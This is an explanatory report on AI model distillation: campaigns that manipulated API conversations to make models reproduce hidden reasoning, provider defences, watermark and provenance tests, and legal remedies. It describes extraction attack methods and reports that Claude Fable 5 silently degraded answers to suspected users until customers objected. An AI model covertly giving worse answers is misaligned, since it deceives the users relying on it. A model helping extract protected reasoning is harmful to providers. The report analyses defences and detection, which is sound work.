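OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a distillation attempt that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

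OpenAI has since made this much harder. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the model is passing its reasoning to outside software. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

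Those figures are averages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An average of 0.2 per cent could mean that every method works once in 500 attempts, or that one method in 500 works every time and a laboratory only needs to find it. Anthropic describes one laboratory that searched this way, sending more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then building a larger campaign on the few that worked.

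Anthropic has similar restrictions. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation that precedes the model's reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits, which is a better use of rate limits than setting a low limit for everyone.

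O'Shei objects that honest customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them to notice when an AI agent has stopped following orders, ideally before it does damage. Some developers also had to change their software to work with Anthropic's new restrictions.

### Altered answers and Claude Fable 5

A provider that suspects distillation can also return a worse answer instead of refusing. If the distiller doesn't notice, the worse answer goes into the training data and the student model learns from it.

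Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 initially degraded its answers to suspect requests without notifying the user. In June 2026, customers objected that they couldn't tell when this was happening, and Anthropic made the intervention visible.

The critics argued, with good reason, that a customer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a quietly degraded answer may rely on it. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, one legitimate request in a thousand would get a degraded answer.

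But visible interventions also help distillers. The laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques needed to know which ones had failed. If the provider had silently degraded its answers instead, the laboratory would have had to check the quality of each one, which is slow and sometimes impossible without already knowing what a good answer looks like.

If providers secretly altered some answers, they would create an evidence problem for an agency. Unless the provider logged the alteration, the customer's copy of an exchange might be the only evidence of what the customer had received. A state accused of distillation could argue that the provider had invented the whole exchange.

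### What the fall of 90 to 99 per cent measures

In October 2026, Anthropic reported "early evidence" that its new defences had made the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This effect is large, but it does not amount to a 90 to 99 per cent fall in distillation. Anyone with an account can still get final answers and summaries, and Anthropic's own student model learned to program well from summarised traces.

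The count also includes only traffic that Anthropic recognises as distillation. If the new defences led some laboratories to disguise their requests better, the measured amount would fall by more than the true amount. The evidence covers a short period, because Anthropic published its results six weeks after the cut-off date for the restriction on new accounts. Anthropic had also changed several other controls at around the same time, so the figure doesn't show which change worked.

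A large distillation campaign could lose most of its exchanges and still have enough to train a model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If a campaign of that size lost 99 per cent, it would still have about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its student models. The same percentage loss would hinder a smaller campaign much more.

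A distiller could also try to make up the loss by sending more requests. The answers in the worked example cost about $120,000, so 10 to 100 times as many would cost $1.2 million to $12 million. A state could afford that, but the extra traffic would be easier to detect. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. Legitimate customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

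The defences were also expensive for Anthropic. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the $15 per million assumed earlier, each trillion would be worth $15 million, although much of the traffic may have been cheaper. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are costly and illicit distillers are paying customers. An agency that relied on providers to police their own sales would need them to keep turning down that money.

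### Where the distillers went

Distillers can respond to stronger defences by switching to another teacher model. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards made this difficult. Its employees then switched to another American company's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

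Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta by November, as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). In December, the technology news site The Information reported that demand had moved to Google's Gemini. Both reports fit Anthropic's warning that distillers would go to less protected models if other companies didn't improve their defences.

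A laboratory that switches to a different teacher model loses something if the new teacher is worse at the task. In late 2026 the difference between the leading American models is often small, so the laboratory may lose little. If it switches to a model with public weights, it can run the teacher on its own machines and leave no usage records.

Laboratories can also buy answers that others have collected. Some intermediaries that sell access to Claude save their users' conversations, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used transcripts from such intermediaries. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect training data.

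Stricter controls on direct access probably make these conversations more valuable. The controls could therefore reduce total distillation while moving some of it from accounts that a provider can watch to a trade that it can't.

### Did the defences delay Chinese models?

The most direct evidence that safeguards have hindered distillation concerns Zhipu. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but hadn't done so by the 26th, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

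That explanation comes from one anonymous person, and the model's size may also have caused delays. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's previous release, and models of that size are difficult to train. A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, when the model was already behind schedule. The same person said the rule could push the release into 2027.

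Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, Zhipu found a way to keep improving while its flagship was late.

The report makes it somewhat more likely that the defences matter, because a company that could easily replace the lost answers would not have been delayed. But a delay of months to a general-purpose flagship model is weak evidence of how well the defences would work against a state that wants one narrow military skill. Such a state needs far fewer answers and can wait longer for them.

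### What usage records have shown

Anthropic's September report suggests that usage records can sometimes show what happened to the answers, as well as who put the questions.

SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it to help develop the internal systems it uses to build models. Requests like these can contain training code, file names and error messages, so they are much better evidence of training than a large number of questions. They may also explain how Anthropic could name three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that it says learned from Claude's reasoning, although it didn't publish the requests. A more careful laboratory would do this work with its own model to avoid leaving such evidence.

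One provider's records may also cover only part of a campaign. When Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills, it used the other American company's model to solve problems and Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Anthropic could see the grading, but most of the answers Zhipu wanted were in the other company's records. An agency would need both companies' records to understand what the student model had learned.

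Records can also mislead an investigator about who sent a request. Anthropic found requests from someone it believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. It also found requests from an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Both people thought they were using a Chinese model, but Moonshot had forwarded the first person's requests to Claude, and DeepSeek had forwarded the second's. An inspector who saw only the text of the requests might have accused the Chinese or Russian military of distilling Claude.

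Searching the text for military subjects could miss dangerous distillation. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning is useful for almost any task. Ordinary programming questions could therefore help train a student model for military use without containing anything an inspector would recognise as military.

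Outsiders can rarely check these points from providers' public accusations. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the campaign it disclosed in September to people associated with Moonshot. The company may have good reasons to keep its evidence private, such as to avoid teaching distillers how it caught them. But an agency couldn't ask other states to accept a claim of jurisdiction based on an accusation they couldn't check.

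### What an agency would need to see

Customer identity is the most important record. The agency would need to know who paid for each account, who used it and, where the customer was a reseller, who received the answers. Most of this information exists only if resellers also keep records, and those that serve distillers have a strong incentive not to.

Token volume is the easiest usage data to collect and reveals the least about customers. A provider could report how many tokens each group of linked accounts received without disclosing any text. These totals would identify customers worth a closer look, but 8 billion tokens may be normal for a large software company, and a careful distiller who collected 100 million would probably go unnoticed.

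The content of the exchanges would help an inspector distinguish distillation from ordinary business, and it is small enough to store easily. At about four bytes per token, 8 billion tokens take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and a trillion tokens fit on one large hard disk.

How long providers keep the records matters because a student model may be discovered years after its training. A military model on an isolated network could remain hidden for most of its working life. If the provider had deleted the text after a few months, the agency might have only billing records, which don't show what the customer asked. Keeping everything for years would conflict with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should keep personal data no longer than they need it. A treaty would therefore have to establish why providers need the data for that long.

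Finally, someone other than the provider has to be able to check the records. The provider could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with the agency. Inspectors who later obtained the log could confirm that nobody had edited it since then. They would still have to find out whether the log was complete and accurate when the fingerprint was made, for example by sending test requests from accounts the provider didn't know about and looking for them in the log.

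### The cost in privacy and trade secrets

The conversations that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages. The requests that DeepSeek forwarded included working login details for a Russian government database and the plans for a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. The people whose information was passed on had not chosen to deal with Anthropic, let alone with an international inspectorate.

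An agency with full access to the text would therefore hold personal data and state secrets from many countries. Its inspectors would come from several countries, some of them rivals. Governments that feared espionage might forbid their companies to cooperate, even if they had nothing to do with distillation.

Giving the agency its logs would also expose the provider's own secrets. The logs could reveal who its customers are, what they pay and how its classifiers work. If they included full reasoning traces, they would be the training data that distillers have tried hard to obtain, and anyone who stole a copy from the agency could train a student model without sending the provider any requests.

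Storing less would reduce these risks. A provider could keep fingerprints of individual answers and delete the text sooner. If inspectors later obtained the student's training data, they could fingerprint it in the same way and look for matches. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the 800,000 answers in the worked example would need only about 26 megabytes. But changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so translating or lightly editing the answers would prevent a match. Fingerprints of many short passages would survive small edits better, but not translation. The method also requires the training data, which a state with a hidden model would least want to hand over.

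Inspectors could also work at the provider's offices. To protect most customers' privacy, they would start with usage volumes and links between accounts, and read text only where these gave a specific reason. But the provider would control much of what the inspectors saw, so this works only if the provider wants the distiller caught.

### Foreign teachers, domestic teachers and published outputs

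A foreign teacher model comes closest to meeting that condition, since its provider loses business to successful distillers. The records would help an agency most if several providers pooled them, because distillers use more than one teacher. But the agency would need the consent of the provider's state, which might prefer to withhold evidence that revealed its intelligence methods or its companies' weaknesses.

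Rate limits and identity checks don't matter if the teacher model is domestic, because the suspect state can run the weights itself. The daily fingerprints of the logs would reveal later changes, but not requests that the state's engineers never logged.

Inspectors seem very unlikely to find the missing requests by comparing the logged usage with the work the chips had done. Producing the answers in the worked example, including those the state later discards, takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about 42,000 chip-hours, or a little over four hours in a data centre with 10,000 chips. This is about 0.05 per cent of the data centre's annual capacity. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but even at 10 per cent of top speed the share would be only 0.2 per cent. Ordinary variation in how busy the chips are would easily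 hide this.

For published outputs, the provider's records cover only the original customer, who may be a programmer using a resold service without knowing that anyone was saving the conversation. SenseTime's purchases are a partial exception because the company also used Claude to build the software that processed the transcripts. A buyer that used its own model for that work would have left nothing in Anthropic's records.

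## Can a model's ancestry be proved from the model itself?

A model's ancestry can sometimes be proved if the original model's provider hid a mark in its answers beforehand and an inspector can question the suspect model. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) used such a mark to detect up to 79 per cent of students, the models trained on those answers, with one false alarm per thousand models that were not students. Tests that don't rely on a mark are less dependable, and a model's statements about its own origins are very weak evidence. A state can prevent all of these tests by never letting outsiders use the model.

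### What each test needs

A provenance test examines a finished model for signs of which other model it learned from. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of access. With white-box access, the inspector has the suspect model's weights and can follow what happens inside it. With black-box access, the inspector can only send questions and examine the replies, which may be text alone or may include the probability of each token.

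| Test | Needed from the teacher's side | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A secret key, in use when the answers were sold, and new answers | Text; weights make the test stronger |
| Prediction of the teacher's text | Answers, preferably with full reasoning | Probabilities, and often an earlier version of the model |
| Similarity of answers | Answers | Text |
| Self-description | Nothing | Text |
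| Planted trait | A quirk given to the teacher beforehand | Text, and the same starting weights as the teacher |

The watermark and the planted trait work only if the provider put them in place before it sold the answers, so nobody can apply them to older cases.

### How a watermark reaches the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider's software adds to text as the model writes it. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking the next token. The green tokens change with the preceding text, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can work out which tokens were green and count them. In 10,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 2,500 would be green, and chance would produce 2,700 or more in only about two of every million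 such texts.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on marked text picks up a faint preference for the green tokens. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on datasets containing different shares of this text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the mark when 5 per cent of the training text carried it. Through an API, they needed about 10 per cent. If the provider had kept the text it sold to the student's developer, 1 per cent was enough with either kind of access. In each case, the probability of such a result from a model not trained on marked text was below 1 in 100,000.

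Those probabilities are reliable only if the statistical test is sound. In their API test, Sander and colleagues gave the suspect model prompts containing marked text, which its answers could repeat. As a result, the test gave overwhelming evidence of training on marked text even for models that had never trained on it, until the researchers stopped counting tokens that followed a phrase from the prompt.

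Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, developed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's text:

1. The inspector puts about 1,900 questions to the suspect and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer.
2. Software calculates how the weights of a third model, the probe, would have to change to make those answers more likely.
3. The teacher answers other questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. The software makes the same calculation for each key.
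4. The software removes the changes that ordinary, unmarked models have in common.
5. It then ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

If b decoys match the suspect at least as well as the real key does, the probability of such a good rank by chance is:

p = (1 + b) / 1,000

If a model is innocent, the real key has one chance in a thousand of ranking first. The inspector can establish this without a collection of innocent models, which is a great advantage when nobody knows which models are innocent. But the provider must have fixed its key in advance, because a dishonest provider could otherwise try many keys and report the one that matched best. An agency would therefore want the provider to deposit a fingerprint of the key before any dispute began.

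Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students from 24 base models. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they detected 79 per cent of the students when the watermark used a window of one token and 45 per cent when it used three. Sander and colleagues' method detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. Chang and colleagues say their test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task. At least one clear exception was an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, which solved 87 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. With the three-token window, the test detected only 24 per cent of the students trained from it. All the students were fairly small, and nearly all the experiments used mathematics.

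Watermarks are also new. Anthropic marks text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. The answers Anthropic says Alibaba collected from Claude between May and July would therefore have no watermark, nor would any from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Zhipu used.

Another way to mark text is to reword the teacher model's reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report that this left a signature in student models, which the researchers could detect with essentially no false alarms.

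None of this helps much with a domestic teacher. The software that picks the tokens adds the usual kind of watermark, which isn't in the weights, so a state running its own copy of the model can leave it out. A watermark in published outputs would survive copying, but it would show only that the student learned from the teacher's text, not who collected the text or whether the developer knew where it came from.

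### What weakens the mark

Mixing other text into the training data dilutes the watermark. With the longer window and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test by Chang and colleagues did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training examples were marked, and detected more than 90 per cent of students once 75 per cent were marked. A laboratory that uses several teachers could fall below the detectable share without trying to hide anything. But the test is also unlikely to flag a developer who picked up a little marked text from the web.

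Further training has mixed effects on the mark. It stayed easy to detect after reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because a serious distiller would probably use that method. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning examples reduced detection to about chance. The researchers could still find traces in most of these fine-tuned students when they had the student's weights and the distiller's own training examples, but a state hiding a model wouldn't hand over the examples.

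Paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training can also remove the signal. Light rewriting left much of it in place, but heavier rewriting removed nearly all of it. Students learned at least as well from the rewritten examples as from the originals, so a distiller could use them without making the student less capable.

The inspector also has to question the model about the subject it was distilled on. When Chang and colleagues trained student models on mathematics and then questioned them about programming and everyday matters, the test did little or no better than chance. They warn that a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out distillation in another.

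If a developer used the teacher only as a grader, much as Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude, the student may have no mark. A grade of "correct" is too short to carry a useful watermark, and the student never learns to imitate the grade.

### Comparing the suspect with its possible teachers

Without a watermark, an inspector can measure how well the suspect predicts a candidate teacher's text. The obvious approach is to see which teacher's answers the suspect finds most probable, but some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier version of the suspect as a reference:

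score = loss(reference) − loss(suspect)

The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the teacher's answer. A high score means the suspect model has become much better at predicting that teacher's answers since the earlier version.

This method picked the right teacher from a list of four for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough for it to identify the teacher. But the researchers had made sure the true teacher was on the list. An agency would usually have to decide whether there was a teacher at all, which is harder.

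To answer that question, the method needs a minimum score gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. The researchers classified 83 per cent of cases correctly when they set this minimum using other students of the same teachers, but 60.5 per cent when the teacher was new. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the true teacher was missing from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for five of the 19 students. It did better on seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, detecting six with no false positives.

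The test also relied heavily on R1's visible reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they identified none of the seven correctly. A provider that hides its model's reasoning could give it to an inspector, but a student model trained only on summaries of that reasoning might not match the full version.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to R1 itself, with an old DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. A second test, based on o1's tendency to use unusual characters, gave a signal for R1 about 13 times as strong as the strongest signal from students that the researchers had deliberately trained on o1. That is suspiciously large, and may be due more to the age of the reference model than to distillation. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund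 the research. The test also can't distinguish between answers that DeepSeek bought and answers it found on web pages, and DeepSeek says its base model did learn from such pages.

Another approach is to train models for comparison. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They detected every student at a 2 per cent significance level, but tested only one teacher and one kind of student.

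It is easier to show which base model a student started from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models through black-box access. They detected 80 to 90 per cent of the models that developers had adapted from another model, by fine-tuning or other means, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches they reported were correct. This would help an agency if the base model had been declared, but it wouldn't identify the teacher.

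Checking how similar two models' answers are is the weakest comparison. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 3.63, while an earlier version of GPT-4o scored only 4.24. The scores rose when the researchers trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, so distillation does increase similarity. But training on similar web text, or on text by human writers given similar instructions, could also increase it. Without models known to be independent, no one can say what score should count as suspicious.

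### Models that give the wrong name

A model that calls itself ChatGPT or Claude was not necessarily trained on that model's output, because many models give wrong names. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey of 190 models, found that about 60 per cent gave a name other than their own at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. In a survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a similar case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, questioned in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin.

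A model can call itself ChatGPT without having been distilled from it, because it may have learned the name from the web. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations there, and a model trained on them learns that an AI assistant often introduces itself as ChatGPT. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that most of the base models tested identified mainly as GPT. The exception was Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. This pattern is what one would expect if the name came from web pages.

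Lee and colleagues tried to make models contradict their official identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another model in 25 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the researchers excluded prompts that contained identity-related words. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights gave a false identity 29 per cent of the time, and the finished assistant 8 per cent. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a higher degree of distillation in base models. A simpler reading is that developers teach a model its name late in training, after the base model has been built. A distiller can do the same, so a model that always gives the right name may still have been distilled from another.

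More specific mistakes are better evidence of a model's ancestry. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 can reproduce the dated version codes developers use to select a Claude model, and that real Claude models never give these codes when describing themselves. But the codes also appear in public software, so Kimi could have learned them there.

The inspector may also be testing the wrong model. If a company forwards requests to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the inspector might find a perfect match with Claude and learn nothing about the company's own model. To rule this out, someone would have to run the company's model weights on a machine with no outside connection.

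### Subliminal learning needs a shared starting point

A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and a student trained on the remaining numbers still came to prefer owls.

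The effect can be very strong. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on ordinary numbers. So a provider could in principle give its model a harmless quirk and later look for it in models it suspects were distilled from its own.

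But the trait passes mainly between models that started from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a mathematical result that, for such models, one small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Models with different starting weights internally represent the same idea in different ways. Blank and colleagues found that the internal pattern for a trait in a model called OLMo made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict.

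A student built on Qwen would therefore probably not pick up a quirk planted in Claude. The test might work if a state started its student from the same base weights as a domestic teacher, but an inspector with access to the weights could then compare them directly.

Even with shared weights, the effect is fragile, so a model that lacks the teacher's quirk may still have been trained on its outputs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights rather than a small add-on. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training and 13 per cent with none, compared with 9 per cent before training. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models.

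### How much a positive result proves

Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of true students and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. How far to trust a positive result depends on how many of the suspects are guilty to begin with. Out of 1,000 suspects:

| True students | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged model is a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | about 90% |
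| 10 | 8 | 9.9 | about 45% |

The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after the test = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Here a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. Chang and colleagues report a 45 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate for the longer window, which would multiply the odds by 450. If one suspect in a hundred is guilty, a positive result at those rates means about an 82 per cent chance of guilt. For an agency making an accusation, a test that misses more than half of the students can therefore be better than one that finds most of them, if it raises far fewer false alarms.

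The odds before the test have to come from other evidence, such as usage records linking the suspect's developer to a large number of queries. An agency that tested every model it could find would start from much lower odds. It might also have to compare each suspect with many teachers. With 50 declared models and a 1 per cent false alarm rate for each comparison, an innocent model would have about a 39 per cent chance of matching at least one, if the errors were independent. With a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

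These error rates come from small models whose history the researchers knew. A state that knew about the tests could prepare for them, so the real detection rate would probably be lower.

### When nobody can question the model

Every test in the table needs some text from the suspect model, and outsiders cannot get any from a secret military model on an isolated network. The provider might still have its key, its reasoning traces and a copy of every answer it sold, but an inspector would have nothing to compare them with.

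Inspectors have the best chance of determining a model's ancestry if it has been publicly released, because they can then test it without the developer's permission. If the military started from a public model, tests on the public version could show what that version had learned from a declared teacher. Those tests would not detect anything the military added later, including through a second round of distillation.

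Leaked weights would allow the same tests, but the agency would have to prove that the file came from the accused state's military. Leaked text would be less useful. Chang and colleagues chose their own questions and collected about a million tokens of answers. A few reports or pieces of malware, perhaps edited by people and without the original questions, would probably support only a suspicion.

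If a treaty gave inspectors the right to enter, they could run the tests on the state's own machines, and the weights would never have to leave the building. At 1,000 tokens a second, collecting a million tokens would take about 17 minutes. It would be harder to confirm that the model they tested was the one the military used. The inspectors would also have to ask the model about the subject in which they suspected distillation, and the state would have good reasons to refuse military questions. If they could ask only about school mathematics, they might find no trace of Claude in a student model that had learned from it how to attack computer networks.

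## Do terms of service give anyone authority over the student?

Terms of service give nobody a right to inspect or control a model trained on the API's answers. They are a contract between a provider and its customer, and they let the provider close the customer's accounts and claim damages. Other private claims give little more control over the model. Governments can add their own penalties, though as of December 2026 the United States does not appear to have penalised any company for distillation.

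### What the terms prohibit

OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* and Google's terms for its Gemini API all forbid customers to use the companies' models to build competing ones. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes the Google terms in its survey of such contracts.

| Contract | Ban on training | Who owns the answers |
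|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 version | No using answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions | The customer |
| Anthropic, in effect since June 2025 | No using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model, or to help anyone else do so | The customer, if it complies with the terms |
| Google, February 2025 version | No using the service to develop models that compete with it, or trying to extract or replicate the underlying model | Google claims no ownership |

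OpenAI has since revised its agreement, but a copy from August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* still gives the customer ownership of the answers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add no separate rule on training.

All three bans apply only if the student competes with the provider, so they may not cover a military model. A model that runs on an isolated network and serves only one army takes no customers from OpenAI. A court might decide that any general language model competes with any other, but a state's lawyers could reasonably argue that theirs does not. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, are broader and forbid using its data to create, train or improve "any other AI service".

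The state would probably break some other term. OpenAI also prohibits customers from reselling access, trading API keys and bypassing usage limits, and its usage policy in early 2025 forbade using its services to develop weapons. Breaking any of these terms would justify closing the account, but they govern how the customer uses the service and have little to do with the student.

### What the provider can do to its customer

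Suppose a trading firm opens an account with OpenAI, accepts the terms of service, buys the 800,000 answers in the earlier example and passes them to a military laboratory.

American courts generally enforce terms that a customer has clicked to accept, as Henderson and Lemley explain, so the contract binds the firm. OpenAI can suspend the account when it discovers a breach. It normally deletes a former customer's data within 30 days, but the agreement lets it keep "Abusive Customer Content" and share information about it where reasonably necessary to prevent harm. That permission may be more useful to an agency than the ban on training.

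OpenAI could also claim damages through private arbitration. The agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months (about $120,000 in this example), unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberate distillation would probably count as wilful. OpenAI would still have to quantify its loss, which Henderson and Lemley expect to be difficult for a company that doesn't claim to own the answers. When they wrote in 2025, providers had suspended accounts for breaching such terms, but none had sought damages or a court order.

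None of this applies to the laboratory, because it never agreed to the terms. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Anthropic's ban on helping others, which ConductAtlas reproduces in full, would make the trading firm's breach clearer but wouldn't bind the laboratory. A provider could argue that the firm acted as the laboratory's agent, or that the laboratory induced the breach, but it would need evidence of dealings between the two.

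A provider could try to claim whatever the student learns by adding a clause to its terms. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, examines how AI companies already use contracts to allocate the learning that builds up in their systems. The added clause would also bind only the customer who accepted it, so it would not bind someone who downloaded a published collection of answers.

### Copyright offers little and may weaken the contract

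Copyright binds people who never signed anything, so it could in principle fill this gap. But American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person, and that a prompt alone will often not be enough. Even if some answers qualified, the providers have assigned their rights in them to the customer. Anthropic makes this assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so it could argue that a distiller never received the rights, but the answers may not be protected by copyright at all.

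The student isn't a copy of the answers either. A court could treat it as a derivative work only if it were substantially similar to a particular protected original. A set of weights will rarely meet that test, even if the model can recite a few passages. Other countries may define authorship more broadly. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, extended protection to some computer-generated works. An agency's copyright claim would therefore vary from country to country.

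Copyright law can also undermine the contract. In the United States, state law mostly governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides conflicting state law. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996, a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database without asking whether anyone held copyright in it. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let the lyrics site Genius use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own.

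A 2024 case in California is closer to distillation. The social network X sued Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold public posts, which X didn't own. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system" through its terms, and that federal law overrode its claims. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning would defeat bans on training competing models. Their prediction rests partly on one trial judge's opinion, and Alsup said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A provider that negotiated the ban individually with a large business customer might do better.

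Providers also have reasons not to test the question in court. They defend using other people's text as fair use, so a judge may be unsympathetic when they object to others learning from theirs. Henderson and Lemley add that companies dependent on web scraping might prefer courts to strike down restrictive terms.

### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Trade-secret law offers the most promising private claim against the laboratory. American law covers people who acquire a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone else obtained it by improper means. The laboratory could therefore be liable even if it never agreed to any terms. A court can also order a defendant to stop using the secret, which might restrict the student itself.

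A trade-secret claim would have to show that there was a secret, which is difficult because a provider sells its answers to anyone who pays and lets the customer keep them. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate because providers work to conceal them. The method of extraction also matters, since trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper means. The claim would be strongest against someone who used false accounts to extract hidden reasoning, and weakest against an honest customer who saved ordinary answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets.

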